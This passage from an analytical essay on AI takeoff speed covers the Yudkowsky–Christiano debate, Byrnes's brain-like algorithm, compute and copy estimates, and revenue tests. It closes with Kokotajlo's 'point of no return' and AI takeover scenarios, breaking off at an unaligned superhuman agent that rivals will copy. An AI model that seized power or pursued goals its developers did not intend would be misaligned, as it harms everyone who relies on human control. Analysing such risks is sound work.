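Doubling the speed of software progress shortens takeoff by more than a year. The tenfold speedup in the table would probably require a self-sustaining loop, in which AI does nearly all the research and experiments don't need to grow with the largest models. A high training requirement makes such a loop harder to achieve if useful experiments have to be large. It also allows a wider gap, and a millionfold gap would double all the times in the table.

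The loop may also improve some abilities much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy's work requires. AI could become very good at optimising code and still lack the data or judgement to run a business or manage a construction project. Software research would then accelerate while takeoff, measured by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, remained slow. The broad abilities could still catch up later if faster research led to AI that learns new kinds of work from much less data.

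## Whether a new algorithm could bring a fast takeoff at small scale

The calculations so far assume that developers will reach human-level AI once they have increased effective compute by enough. Some people think the main thing missing is a new algorithm. They expect that today's methods will never reach human level at any affordable scale, but that the right algorithm would need very little compute. If they are right, takeoff could begin in a small laboratory and be over within months, and a training requirement estimated from existing algorithms would be a poor guide to its speed.

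### Yudkowsky's case for a threshold

In their debate about takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) agree that slightly worse versions of a powerful AI will come first, but Yudkowsky doesn't think those versions will have nearly as much impact.

His example from physics is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A pile's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold at a factor of 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001. Two such piles would have almost the same design, but only the second would sustain a chain reaction. An hour before the Chicago pile could sustain one, it was very close to doing so but still useless as a source of power. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold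 for AI that improves itself.

This is the same kind of threshold as a loop strength of 1 in AI research. How abrupt the change is at the threshold depends on how long each round takes. A generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month and the factor were 1.001, ten years would bring only a 13% improvement. So the analogy supports a fast takeoff only if the rounds are very short or the factor soon rises well above 1. Yudkowsky thinks AI could improve itself much faster than people have, because it could read its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies.

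Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution. Chimpanzees have, by his rough estimate, at least 95% of the human brain's "technology", but far less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors. Since evolution works by adding a few genes at a time, he concludes that a small change in design can make a mind far more general. AI researchers might come across a similar change.

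Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, so if general reasoning helps, they will build it in as early as they can, even in a weak and clumsy form. Yudkowsky answers that this explains why AI might turn out differently but doesn't show that it will. Human brains are also about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, so comparing the two species doesn't separate the effect of a new design from the effect of more scale.

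Yudkowsky expected few economic signs of an approaching takeoff. In his example, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and approval takes most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. In his central forecast, the world economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm

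In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) suggests that the missing idea might be a learning algorithm like the brain's. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely fast takeoff.) He expects that large language models will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them, and that someone will discover the brain-like algorithm, probably within 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes's evidence for such an algorithm is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same layered structure, which start out random and learn from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People have since used the same kind of brain to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, but Byrnes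 infers that its learning algorithm is fairly simple.

Byrnes also expects the last part of the work to go quickly. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which made them useful early but, in his view, makes it hard for them to go much beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it superhuman after that took little more.

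He estimates that going from a system that is clearly relevant to AGI to one that far surpasses people would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. A single training run might even be enough. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about language models, AI systems do the equivalent of millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

The takeoff Byrnes describes doesn't depend on AI doing AI research. He thinks that by the time AI was good enough to help much with that research, it would already be close to superhuman at everything else. In Davidson's terms, language models might automate some cognitive tasks over several years, and the new system would then automate the rest almost at once.

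### How little compute it might need

Without Cotra's thousandfold adjustment, the lifetime anchor is about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 30 years of computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much.

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will need even less training compute, 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is a thousandth of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI. He assumed that researchers had already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient, so the first version could need much more computing power.

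| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Cost | Time on 700,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 25,000 times less | $20,000 | About a minute |
| As efficient as a brain over 30 years | 10²⁴ | 500 times less | $1 million | 1 hour |
| A thousand times less efficient than a brain | 10²⁷ | 2 times more | $1 billion | 6 weeks |

The costs are calculated assuming the same price per FLOP as Grok 4's training, and the times assuming that the chips run at 40% of their top speed. The 700,000 H100s match the computing power of Amazon's site in New Carlisle.

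If the brain's efficiency is the right standard, developers already have the hardware a new algorithm would need, and the data centres they use for language models would become a compute overhang. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the New Carlisle site could also run about 280,000 copies at human speed. This would greatly reduce the shortage of copies that might otherwise slow a takeoff with a low training requirement.

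These figures depend on whether ordinary chips can run a brain-like algorithm efficiently. Byrnes called 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound on the speed needed to run an AGI, and noted that a gaming card is about that fast. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics cards reach such speeds only when multiplying dense tables of numbers. The brain's operations are sparse, with only a small share of its connections active at any moment. A chip that handles sparse operations poorly would do useful work at much less than its rated speed.

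The calculation also doesn't show that anyone can find the algorithm. In its report on the brain's computing power, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, cautions that enough compute must be combined with the right software, which may be very hard to create. Human-level AI could therefore be a long way off even if it needs very little compute.

### Why Christiano expects weaker versions first

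Christiano replies that many people usually compete to improve any technology that makes money, and they make the easy improvements first. A new system therefore usually replaces one that is only slightly worse and already profitable. He argues that if an AI can improve itself to an extreme level in a day, an AI built years earlier could probably have done it in a month, so takeoff would have started with the earlier AI.

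Christiano expects AI to overtake people as the main source of AI progress when it is about as fast as they are. For example, AI might first double the speed of AI research, then double it again over the next six months and again over the following three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would fit into one year. So he also expects a rapid final stage, but only after a period in which AI visibly speeds up research and earns a great deal of money.

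The two disagreed about what AlphaGo had shown. AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Yudkowsky considered it a clear break with earlier progress. In a follow-up discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to measure the break. Christiano noted that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength. DeepMind rated AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at that rate but took about five. After considering how much of the gain was due to faster hardware and inflated ratings, he concluded that AlphaZero was probably about ten years ahead of the trend.

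Christiano admitted that the ten-year jump in Go was bigger than he had first said. But he thought it happened because so few people had worked on the game. Individual programmers had built the best earlier systems, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He didn't expect such a jump in a field where companies were already spending as much as they could.

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme precedent Christiano finds plausible for AI. Even so, the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars. The bomb also came from the country that was already investing most in weapons, since the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending at the time.

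Yudkowsky thinks that important inventions often come from places where few people are investing. For example, the Wright brothers developed their aeroplane with a tiny fraction of what the world spent on developing vehicles. In his view, a trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive prototype came from a project that nobody else believed in. Byrnes concedes that such inventions are rare when there are large profits to make, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of ideas that people could have had earlier.

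Whether brain-like AI could repeat AlphaGo's jump therefore depends partly on how neglected it is, and it is probably less neglected than in 2021. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes large investments in alternatives such as world models (AI that learns to predict how its surroundings will change) and pure reinforcement learning. With more groups looking for brain-like AI, someone is more likely to publish or sell a weak version before anyone has a strong one.

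Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagree about why nobody has found the algorithm yet. One says neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding it, and sees no reason to expect success within ten years. Another replies that training runs of the necessary size only recently became affordable. If so, past failures are weaker evidence against finding it soon than they seem, because most researchers never had enough compute to tell a good algorithm from a bad one.

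In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applies Christiano's argument to brain-like AI. He expects early versions to be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps a thousand times less. By the figures in the table, such a version would take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, so only the largest developers could build it. They could also combine it with language models or train it on human text, which would make it useful sooner. He thinks someone with a large cluster would have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train superhuman AI on a gaming card.

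If brain-like algorithms improved 3x a year, as algorithms for language models have, closing a thousandfold gap in efficiency would take a little over six years, or three years at 10x a year. Byrnes denies that the rate of progress in language models is a guide to progress in brain-like algorithms. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models improve through a long series of small gains only because they rely so heavily on data and compute. He also expects researchers who understand the brain's algorithm in outline to overcome the remaining obstacles quickly, helped by about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

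Greenblatt's argument is more convincing for the first working versions. Researchers rarely make a new method efficient before they make it work, and a developer with plenty of chips doesn't need to wait for an efficient version. But his argument is about how long takeoff lasts, and it doesn't show that outsiders would notice it. A large developer could keep an inefficient early version secret while improving it.

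### AI revenue as a test

Christiano proposed a rough numerical test in a 2023 online exchange with Byrnes. Before economic growth becomes explosive, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year if takeoff is slow, and less if it is fast. Supporters of the fast view rarely specify an amount, and Christiano assumed that they spread their probability evenly over the powers of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion a year.

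Each time revenue passes a level without a takeoff, this rules out versions of the fast view in which takeoff happens below that level. The slow view implies that revenue would pass all these levels, so it becomes relatively more likely.

| Annual AI revenue | Share of the fast view ruled out | Shift in the odds towards slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5x |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2x |
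| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3x |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6x |

Christiano guessed that these systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion within another two or three years, if not sooner. He also thought that 2023 technology could eventually earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further advances.

Revenue has grown faster than he guessed. The figures below are run rates, which scale up a company's recent revenue to a full year:

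- OpenAI passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).
- OpenAI passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026).
- OpenAI was near $70 billion in late September, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026).
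- Anthropic passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

The $70 billion figure is the most doubtful, since it would mean that OpenAI's revenue had grown by up to three-quarters in about seven weeks. The two companies together were bringing in about $105 billion a year with the lower OpenAI figure and $135 billion with the higher one, but the choice makes little difference to the test, because either total shifts the odds by about three to one against a fast takeoff. Someone who had given a fast takeoff a 50% chance should lower that to 25%, and someone who had given it 90% should lower that to 75%.

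The test is asymmetric, as Christiano acknowledges, because until takeoff happens, rising revenue can only count against the fast view. The slow view hasn't yet passed the whole test, since revenue would have to grow roughly another hundredfold to reach $10 trillion.

It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky should lose as much as the table suggests. When Christiano asked him in 2021 what the world might look like ten years later without AGI, his answer included AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. He was more skeptical of Christiano's forecast that investment and revenue would both reach trillions of dollars, which he said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Neither has clearly reached that level yet, but investment is getting close. Four companies alone are expected to spend $725 billion on capital expenditures in 2026, though not all of it on AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026,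 *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*).

Yudkowsky also suggested looking at how revenue from coding assistants grew. Christiano would win if it rose along a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier. Christiano imagined that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. According to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80x in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for 10x. Both therefore roughly tripled in three months, while the plan implied 1.8-fold growth. That is jumpier than Christiano's example, but far from a product going from no revenue to an enormous amount at once.

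### Whether language models are evidence about a different kind of AI

Byrnes objected that the test misrepresents his view. He doesn't consider language models early versions of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies no forecast of their revenue. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium but is no less credible for that. To forecast AI revenue, he would look at the markets that AI could enter. Translation alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so $1 billion of AI revenue would not be surprising.

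Christiano answered that if language models transform the economy first, takeoff will have been slow, whatever comes afterwards. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has to expect that language models will stop short of transforming the economy, or that a new algorithm will arrive before they do so. He asked where Byrnes thought they would stop, and why they could earn $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion.

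Byrnes expected large language models to level off at helping skilled people instead of replacing them, and to affect the world at most about as much as the internet has. That prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2023, because Anthropic now rates AI as doing a growing share of the company's own research with only high-level supervision. However, no AI system has met Byrnes's standard for AGI, which is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without any human help.

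AI revenue is therefore weak evidence about whether a much more efficient algorithm exists, but stronger evidence about whether AI would have barely changed the world by the time one arrived. The longer language models keep improving, the less plausible Byrnes's prediction of a sudden arrival in a world much like today's becomes, even if he is right about the brain.

Greenblatt thinks that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models will have "basically scaled" to it, or to the full automation of AI research. He counts reinforcement learning on top of a language model as part of this scaling. He says he hasn't thought the figure through carefully, but can't easily imagine going below 30% or above 90%. He gives only about a 30% chance that scaling language models will be the main route to superhuman AI.

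The other 35% also covers new methods that appear first on a large cluster, so it isn't the probability of a takeoff at small scale. Greenblatt gives about 3% to the most extreme version, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to a superhuman one in under two weeks. This estimate assumes that no better-equipped group has built powerful AI first and that other groups aren't deliberately holding back. For comparison, 32 H100s would take about 18 days to perform the 2 × 10²² FLOP of Byrnes's guess.

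### What sudden jumps in ability show

Abilities can appear suddenly even when the underlying progress is smooth. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an AI system has to get every one right. Its chance of finishing is its reliability on a single step raised to the power of 100.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

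If errors on single steps fell steadily, the share of tasks finished would stay near zero and then rise rapidly. Christiano thinks the spikes people have reported in language models' abilities are mostly measurement artefacts of this kind.

But the jump in finished tasks is real for anyone using the system. Yudkowsky gives the example of a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but is almost worthless because of the other 1%. When AI no longer needs a person to check its work, the cost of that person disappears all at once. So what firms do can change suddenly even if progress on a benchmark is smooth.

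Jumps like this would cause a fast takeoff only if many of them happened at about the same time. Tasks differ in length and in how much reliability they need, so AI normally passes the threshold for each at a different time, and the overall change is more gradual. Many jumps could coincide if a single missing ability were holding back most of the remaining work. Byrnes proposed one in 2023, the ability to keep forming new concepts, correct one's own mistakes and remember the results permanently. He thought that language models could do this a little, but would go badly wrong if they repeated it indefinitely. A system that could keep going without accumulating errors would be like a nuclear pile with a multiplication factor above 1.

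The measurements so far don't show a jump of that kind. GPT-4.5's performance was roughly in line with the trend across smaller models. If the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores had reflected the missing ability, AI should soon have become capable of professional work, but a later version of the same model still fell short on Epoch AI's everyday tasks.

This evidence is mainly about language models and gradual improvements to them, so it can't rule out a jump from an algorithm nobody has tried. Researchers might not anticipate such a jump. Yudkowsky noted that a decisive new method might at first show no advantage on popular benchmarks, while improving much faster with scale on tasks that few people were measuring. Transformers are a mild precedent, since their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Christiano replied that even transformers caused no large break in the overall trend compared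 with building bigger models.

Greenblatt puts the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% before AI becomes vastly superhuman. He equates two years of progress with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute. An advance of that size would cover two-thirds of Davidson's four orders of magnitude in a single step.

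## How much further it is from human-level to superhuman AI

Davidson's model stops when AI can automate every cognitive task, which is about where Bostrom starts measuring takeoff. Superhuman AI, which far surpasses the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could follow within months or take decades. Developers have three ways to get there:

- They can train a larger model.
- They can find better algorithms and train a new model with the same amount of compute.
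- They can run many copies of the human-level model, faster than people think, and have them divide up the work.

The copies could be superhuman as a group even if no single copy were smarter than a person, just as a company can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone. They could also look for better algorithms, so developers would probably use all three routes together.

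### Larger training runs and better algorithms

Nobody knows how much more effective compute superhuman AI needs than human-level AI. One rough guess comes from Davidson's extrapolation from brain sizes, which implies that a hundred times as much compute adds about 120 IQ points. At the recent growth rate of 10.7x a year, effective compute rises a hundredfold in just under two years. If training runs stopped growing and only algorithms improved, at 3x a year, the same increase would take 4.2 years. Neither estimate includes the help that human-level AI would give to the research.

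In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that the distance from human-level to superhuman AI is short. In many fields, AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years, and the gap between an expert and a genius is smaller. Chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. But he notes that training data make it easier to improve within the human range than beyond it. Game programs got around this by playing against themselves, which is hard to do in fields like law or management, where a program can't check its answers.

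New training runs also take time. According to *Counting AGIs* (2024), frontier runs commonly last about 100 days, and none has lasted more than 180. A developer could fit only three consecutive 100-day runs into a year. Better algorithms could shorten them. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same cluster could reach the same performance in ten days.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

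Running copies doesn't require a new training run. A developer that has just trained a human-level model already has the cluster that trained it, and can use the same chips to run it:

copies = training compute / (training time in seconds × FLOP per second for each copy)

A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, requires a cluster running at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP per second. If each copy of the trained model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, the cluster can run roughly 100 million copies. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period needs a cluster a thousand times smaller, which can run only about 100,000 copies.

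This calculation assumes that every human-level model needs the same compute to run, but under the compute-optimal rule, a larger training run produces a larger model, and each copy needs more compute. A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and Davidson counts ten tokens a second as the work of one person. A compute-optimal run of 10³⁰ FLOP produces a model with 91 trillion parameters, so each copy needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

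| Training compute (FLOP) | Copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each | Copies of a compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 120,000 | 2 million |
| 10²⁸ | 1.2 million | 6 million |
| 10²⁹ | 12 million | 20 million |
| 10³⁰ | 120 million | 63 million |

In the last column, the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute, so a training run 1,000 times larger gives about 32 times as many copies. The actual growth rate could lie between those in the two columns. *Counting AGIs* discusses an estimate by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost of running frontier models roughly flat. He pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had when it came out. If that continues, the number of copies grows in proportion to the size of the cluster.

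The number of tokens that equals a person's work is also uncertain. *Counting AGIs* gives benchmarks from 1.2 tokens a second, the speed of typing, to 13. A token from an AI system may also accomplish less than a token of human thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A person working at ten tokens a second would use 36,000 in that time, so GPT-5 used 3 to 28 times as many. Dividing the 63 million copies in the table by that ratio would leave between 2 and 23 million.

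Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 to run about 7 million digital workers on the tasks AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same hardware's computing power by the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives about 100,000 workers, roughly 70 times fewer.

If developers reach human level with a smaller model that thinks for longer, each copy takes more compute to run, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that fewer copies could run at once. The first human-level AI might then be a demonstration that uses a large share of a data centre, and people would have some time before it became cheap enough to run many copies.

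Developers can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. If the hardware allows it, a cluster that can run 63 million copies at human speed could run about 1.3 million at 50 times that speed. Each would do a year of thinking in about a week, which helps with problems whose steps must be done in order. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at that speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute.

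### Davidson's argument for less than a year

Davidson's best guess is that superhuman AI arrives less than a year after human-level AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. He reasons as follows:

1. Human researchers already double the efficiency of AI software about once a year.
2. With human-level AI, a developer could multiply the labour in software research by more than ten. The copies wouldn't need sleep, might think much faster than people, and would already be superhuman at some tasks.
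3. The first doubling after human-level AI would therefore take a month or less.
4. Later doublings would more likely than not come faster still, until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude.

Even without further acceleration, twelve monthly doublings would make software about 4,000 times more efficient. Davidson also expects the supply of chips to be growing quickly by then, because AI would have spent years helping to design them and run the factories. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper similarly suggest that a laboratory could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold once AI can replace its staff, and reach vastly superhuman AI in under a year.

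It is doubtful that more labour would lead to faster doublings, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Extending the earlier estimates of how much faster labour must become to double the speed of AI progress still shows how much the training requirement could matter. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier companies together employ around 10,000 people, so 2 million copies would multiply their labour by 200 and 63 million would multiply it by 6,300.

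| Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Progress with 2 million copies (10²⁷ FLOP run) | Progress with 63 million copies (10³⁰ FLOP run) |
|---|---|---|
| 5x (Redwood Research) | 10x faster | 43x faster |
| 8x (AI Futures Model) | 6x faster | 18x faster |
| 40x (Anthropic) | 3x faster | 5x faster |

At these speeds, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms would take between five weeks and a year and a half, compared with 4.2 years at the normal pace. The speeds are probably too high, since they are calculated as if a thousand workers were equal to one worker who is a thousand times faster. Nobody has observed research with so much more labour than usual. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

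A large training requirement would delay human-level AI but make its arrival more abrupt in one respect, because developers could immediately put many more copies to work. With a small requirement, the first copies might not greatly outnumber the human researchers already at work, unless the developer had many more chips than it used for training.

But the copies and the experiments would compete for the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company short of compute for experiments should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. This seems too strong for a very large cluster. By the figures above, 100,000 copies would take up about 5% of the cluster behind a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but less than 0.2% of the one behind a 10³⁰ FLOP run. Even if each copy needed 28 times as many tokens, they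 would take up only about 4% of the larger cluster, so they would be worth running if they chose experiments slightly better than people do.

The larger cluster has the opposite disadvantage if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka moderated, Kokotajlo said that AI engineers could produce runaway software progress even if the supply of compute didn't grow faster. But if he believed AGI needed a model of 100 trillion parameters, he said, he would expect faster engineers to use up the easy improvements and then have to wait for bigger computers. A compute-optimal model of that size takes about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP to train, close to the example above. That wait would come before human-level AI, though. Once developers had built the computers and trained the model, they could run tens of millions of copies of it on those computers.

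### Alexander's estimates

Alexander is less confident than Davidson that the transition from human-level to superhuman AI will be short. He gives separate estimates for three periods, each starting when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| What happens by the end of the period | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
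| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | |
| AI with its own laboratories and factories could achieve a century of technological progress in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

His median time to superhuman AI is shorter than his median time to widespread use. So in most of the futures he considers, AI becomes smarter than any person before human-level AI has spread through the economy.

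Alexander and Davidson differ partly because they define the period differently. Davidson starts it when AI can do essentially all cognitive tasks, while Alexander starts it when AI can do 90% of jobs. If automating the last tenth of jobs takes two years, that alone makes Alexander's period two years longer. But Alexander also lets separate systems count, so one could surpass Einstein in physics and another Mozart in music, which is easier than building one system that does both.

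The rest of the difference is about how strongly AI will speed up its own development, which Alexander calls one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He also thinks AI may beat experts in head-to-head tests while still having absurd weaknesses, such as losing track of the problem halfway through. A genius needs many skills at once, so AI might have to improve its weakest skills before it could surpass a genius.

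### Erdil's case for a slower passage

In the dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Erdil described a future in which even a 10³⁰ FLOP training run isn't enough to replace people at most work. Training runs reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years and then grow slowly, because developers can't get enough chips. AI is very good at some things but fails strangely at others, just as GPT-4 could write programs but apparently couldn't play noughts and crosses. Engineers fix these faults over decades. Erdil expected AI to help with AI research in this future, but also to lose track in long chains of reasoning and to have poor intuitions about which research to pursue.

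All three participants thought transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something quite different, was important. Cotra expected AI systems that work as engineers to be excellent at coding because developers had trained them for it, but not to learn a new trade the way a person does. She compared them to grizzly bears, which have an instinct for catching salmon. She thought they could still speed up AI research a great deal. She expected only a few years to pass between the first system that meets some reasonable definition of AGI and one that transfers skills as well as people do.

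Erdil agreed that his forecast would move closer to Cotra's if an AI trained on some kinds of video game became decent at an unfamiliar kind after about an hour of play. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 resemble this, but its games are much simpler than commercial ones. Other parts of Erdil's forecast have already turned out too slow. He thought individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year by 2033, and OpenAI passed that level by 2026. He has also shortened his median estimate for when remote work will be automated, from 40 years away in the dialogue to 30 in a later comment on it.

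Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, shortened it again to about 20 years. He still gives only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute at most doubles. He thinks a researcher's real job is too messy to automate much earlier than other remote work, and that a shortage of experiments and real-world data would stop the acceleration. He admits these arguments are not very strong. If they are wrong, he considers runaway software progress about as likely as not.

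Erdil also doubts that the first human-level systems will run on little computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and perhaps a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks like researching a question on the web. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution prepared people to do well. He therefore assumes that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 matched the brains of only about 4 million people. He calculates that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the computing power of all human brains.

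This argument supports a late arrival of human-level AI better than it supports slow progress beyond it. In Erdil's scenario, human-level AI arrives in a world that already has enormous computing power. He expects very rapid growth once AI has automated much of the economy, because AI could then expand chip production and data collection along with research. The pace after human level would depend on how fast the economy could build, which would be slower than progress through software alone but could still be very fast by historical standards.

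Many copies of one model also share its weaknesses. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error half the time. Ten independent reviewers will all miss it only about once in a thousand cases, but if ten copies of a model have the same blind spot, they will all miss it every time. Adding more copies doesn't help, so the large numbers in the table may overstate what the copies could do together. Developers can reduce the problem by using several different models. Similarity also has an advantage, because developers can correct a weakness in every copy at once, whereas a new human employee has to learn the same lesson from the beginning.

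### Limits outside the data centre

Some research is limited by the speed of physical experiments. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the speed of a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments. AI could shorten the wait by designing better experiments, running more of them at once or replacing some with simulations, but it can't make cells grow or patients recover at 50 times their normal speed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced less by 2030 than the digital parts. Superhuman ability in mathematics or programming could therefore come well before superhuman ability in biology, where some of the necessary data don't exist yet.

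Production has similar limits. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI would raise world output only about sixfold if nobody built more machines and equipment. People may also be slow to put AI to use. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take a few years, and perhaps a decade, to transform the economy.

These limits are the main reason Alexander expects it to take longer to reach a century of progress in a year than to reach superhuman intelligence. New technology usually comes from many people tinkering with the technology they already have. If each generation of technology takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a century of such generations into one year. He doesn't consider the argument decisive, because people now discover more in a year than they did in the century before 4000 BC.

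AI could also remain near human level for years for reasons unrelated to its abilities. *Counting AGIs* suggests that governments alarmed by human-level AI might halt development, companies might stop under their own safety commitments, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. The number of copies would then largely determine how much the world changed. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the American workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. Two million copies would add only about 1.5%.

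## How forecasters reason about an AI-induced point of no return

Takeoff forecasts usually predict when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to automate every cognitive task. People who want to make AI less dangerous also need to know how long they can still make a difference. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that they should forecast the end of that period, which he called the point of no return, instead of the day when AI takes control.

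People usually use "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems hold political power, give people orders and control the use of force. Kokotajlo thinks it could become too late to prevent a takeover years before it happens, and years before anyone deploys superhuman AI or world output grows fast enough to double within four years. The philosopher Toby Ord had made the same point about existential risks, which threaten extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The effects of climate change, for example, come long after the emissions that cause them, so Ord recommends focusing on the time when people can still act.

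Kokotajlo wrote the essay because the question kept coming up in conversations about careers. A plan that takes ten years to produce results is a poor choice if the point of no return is five years away. If there were a 10% chance of passing it each year, a five-year project would have a 59% chance of being ready in time, and a ten-year project a 35% chance. He later added that people choosing a career should allow for points of no return that AI doesn't cause, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

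### Three ways to lose influence

Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could be too late before AI holds any political power:

- **An unaligned system that others will soon copy.** A developer has a superhuman AI agent that it hasn't released. Nobody knows how to align it, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. Other developers will soon build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The only thing that could oppose their systems is another unaligned system.
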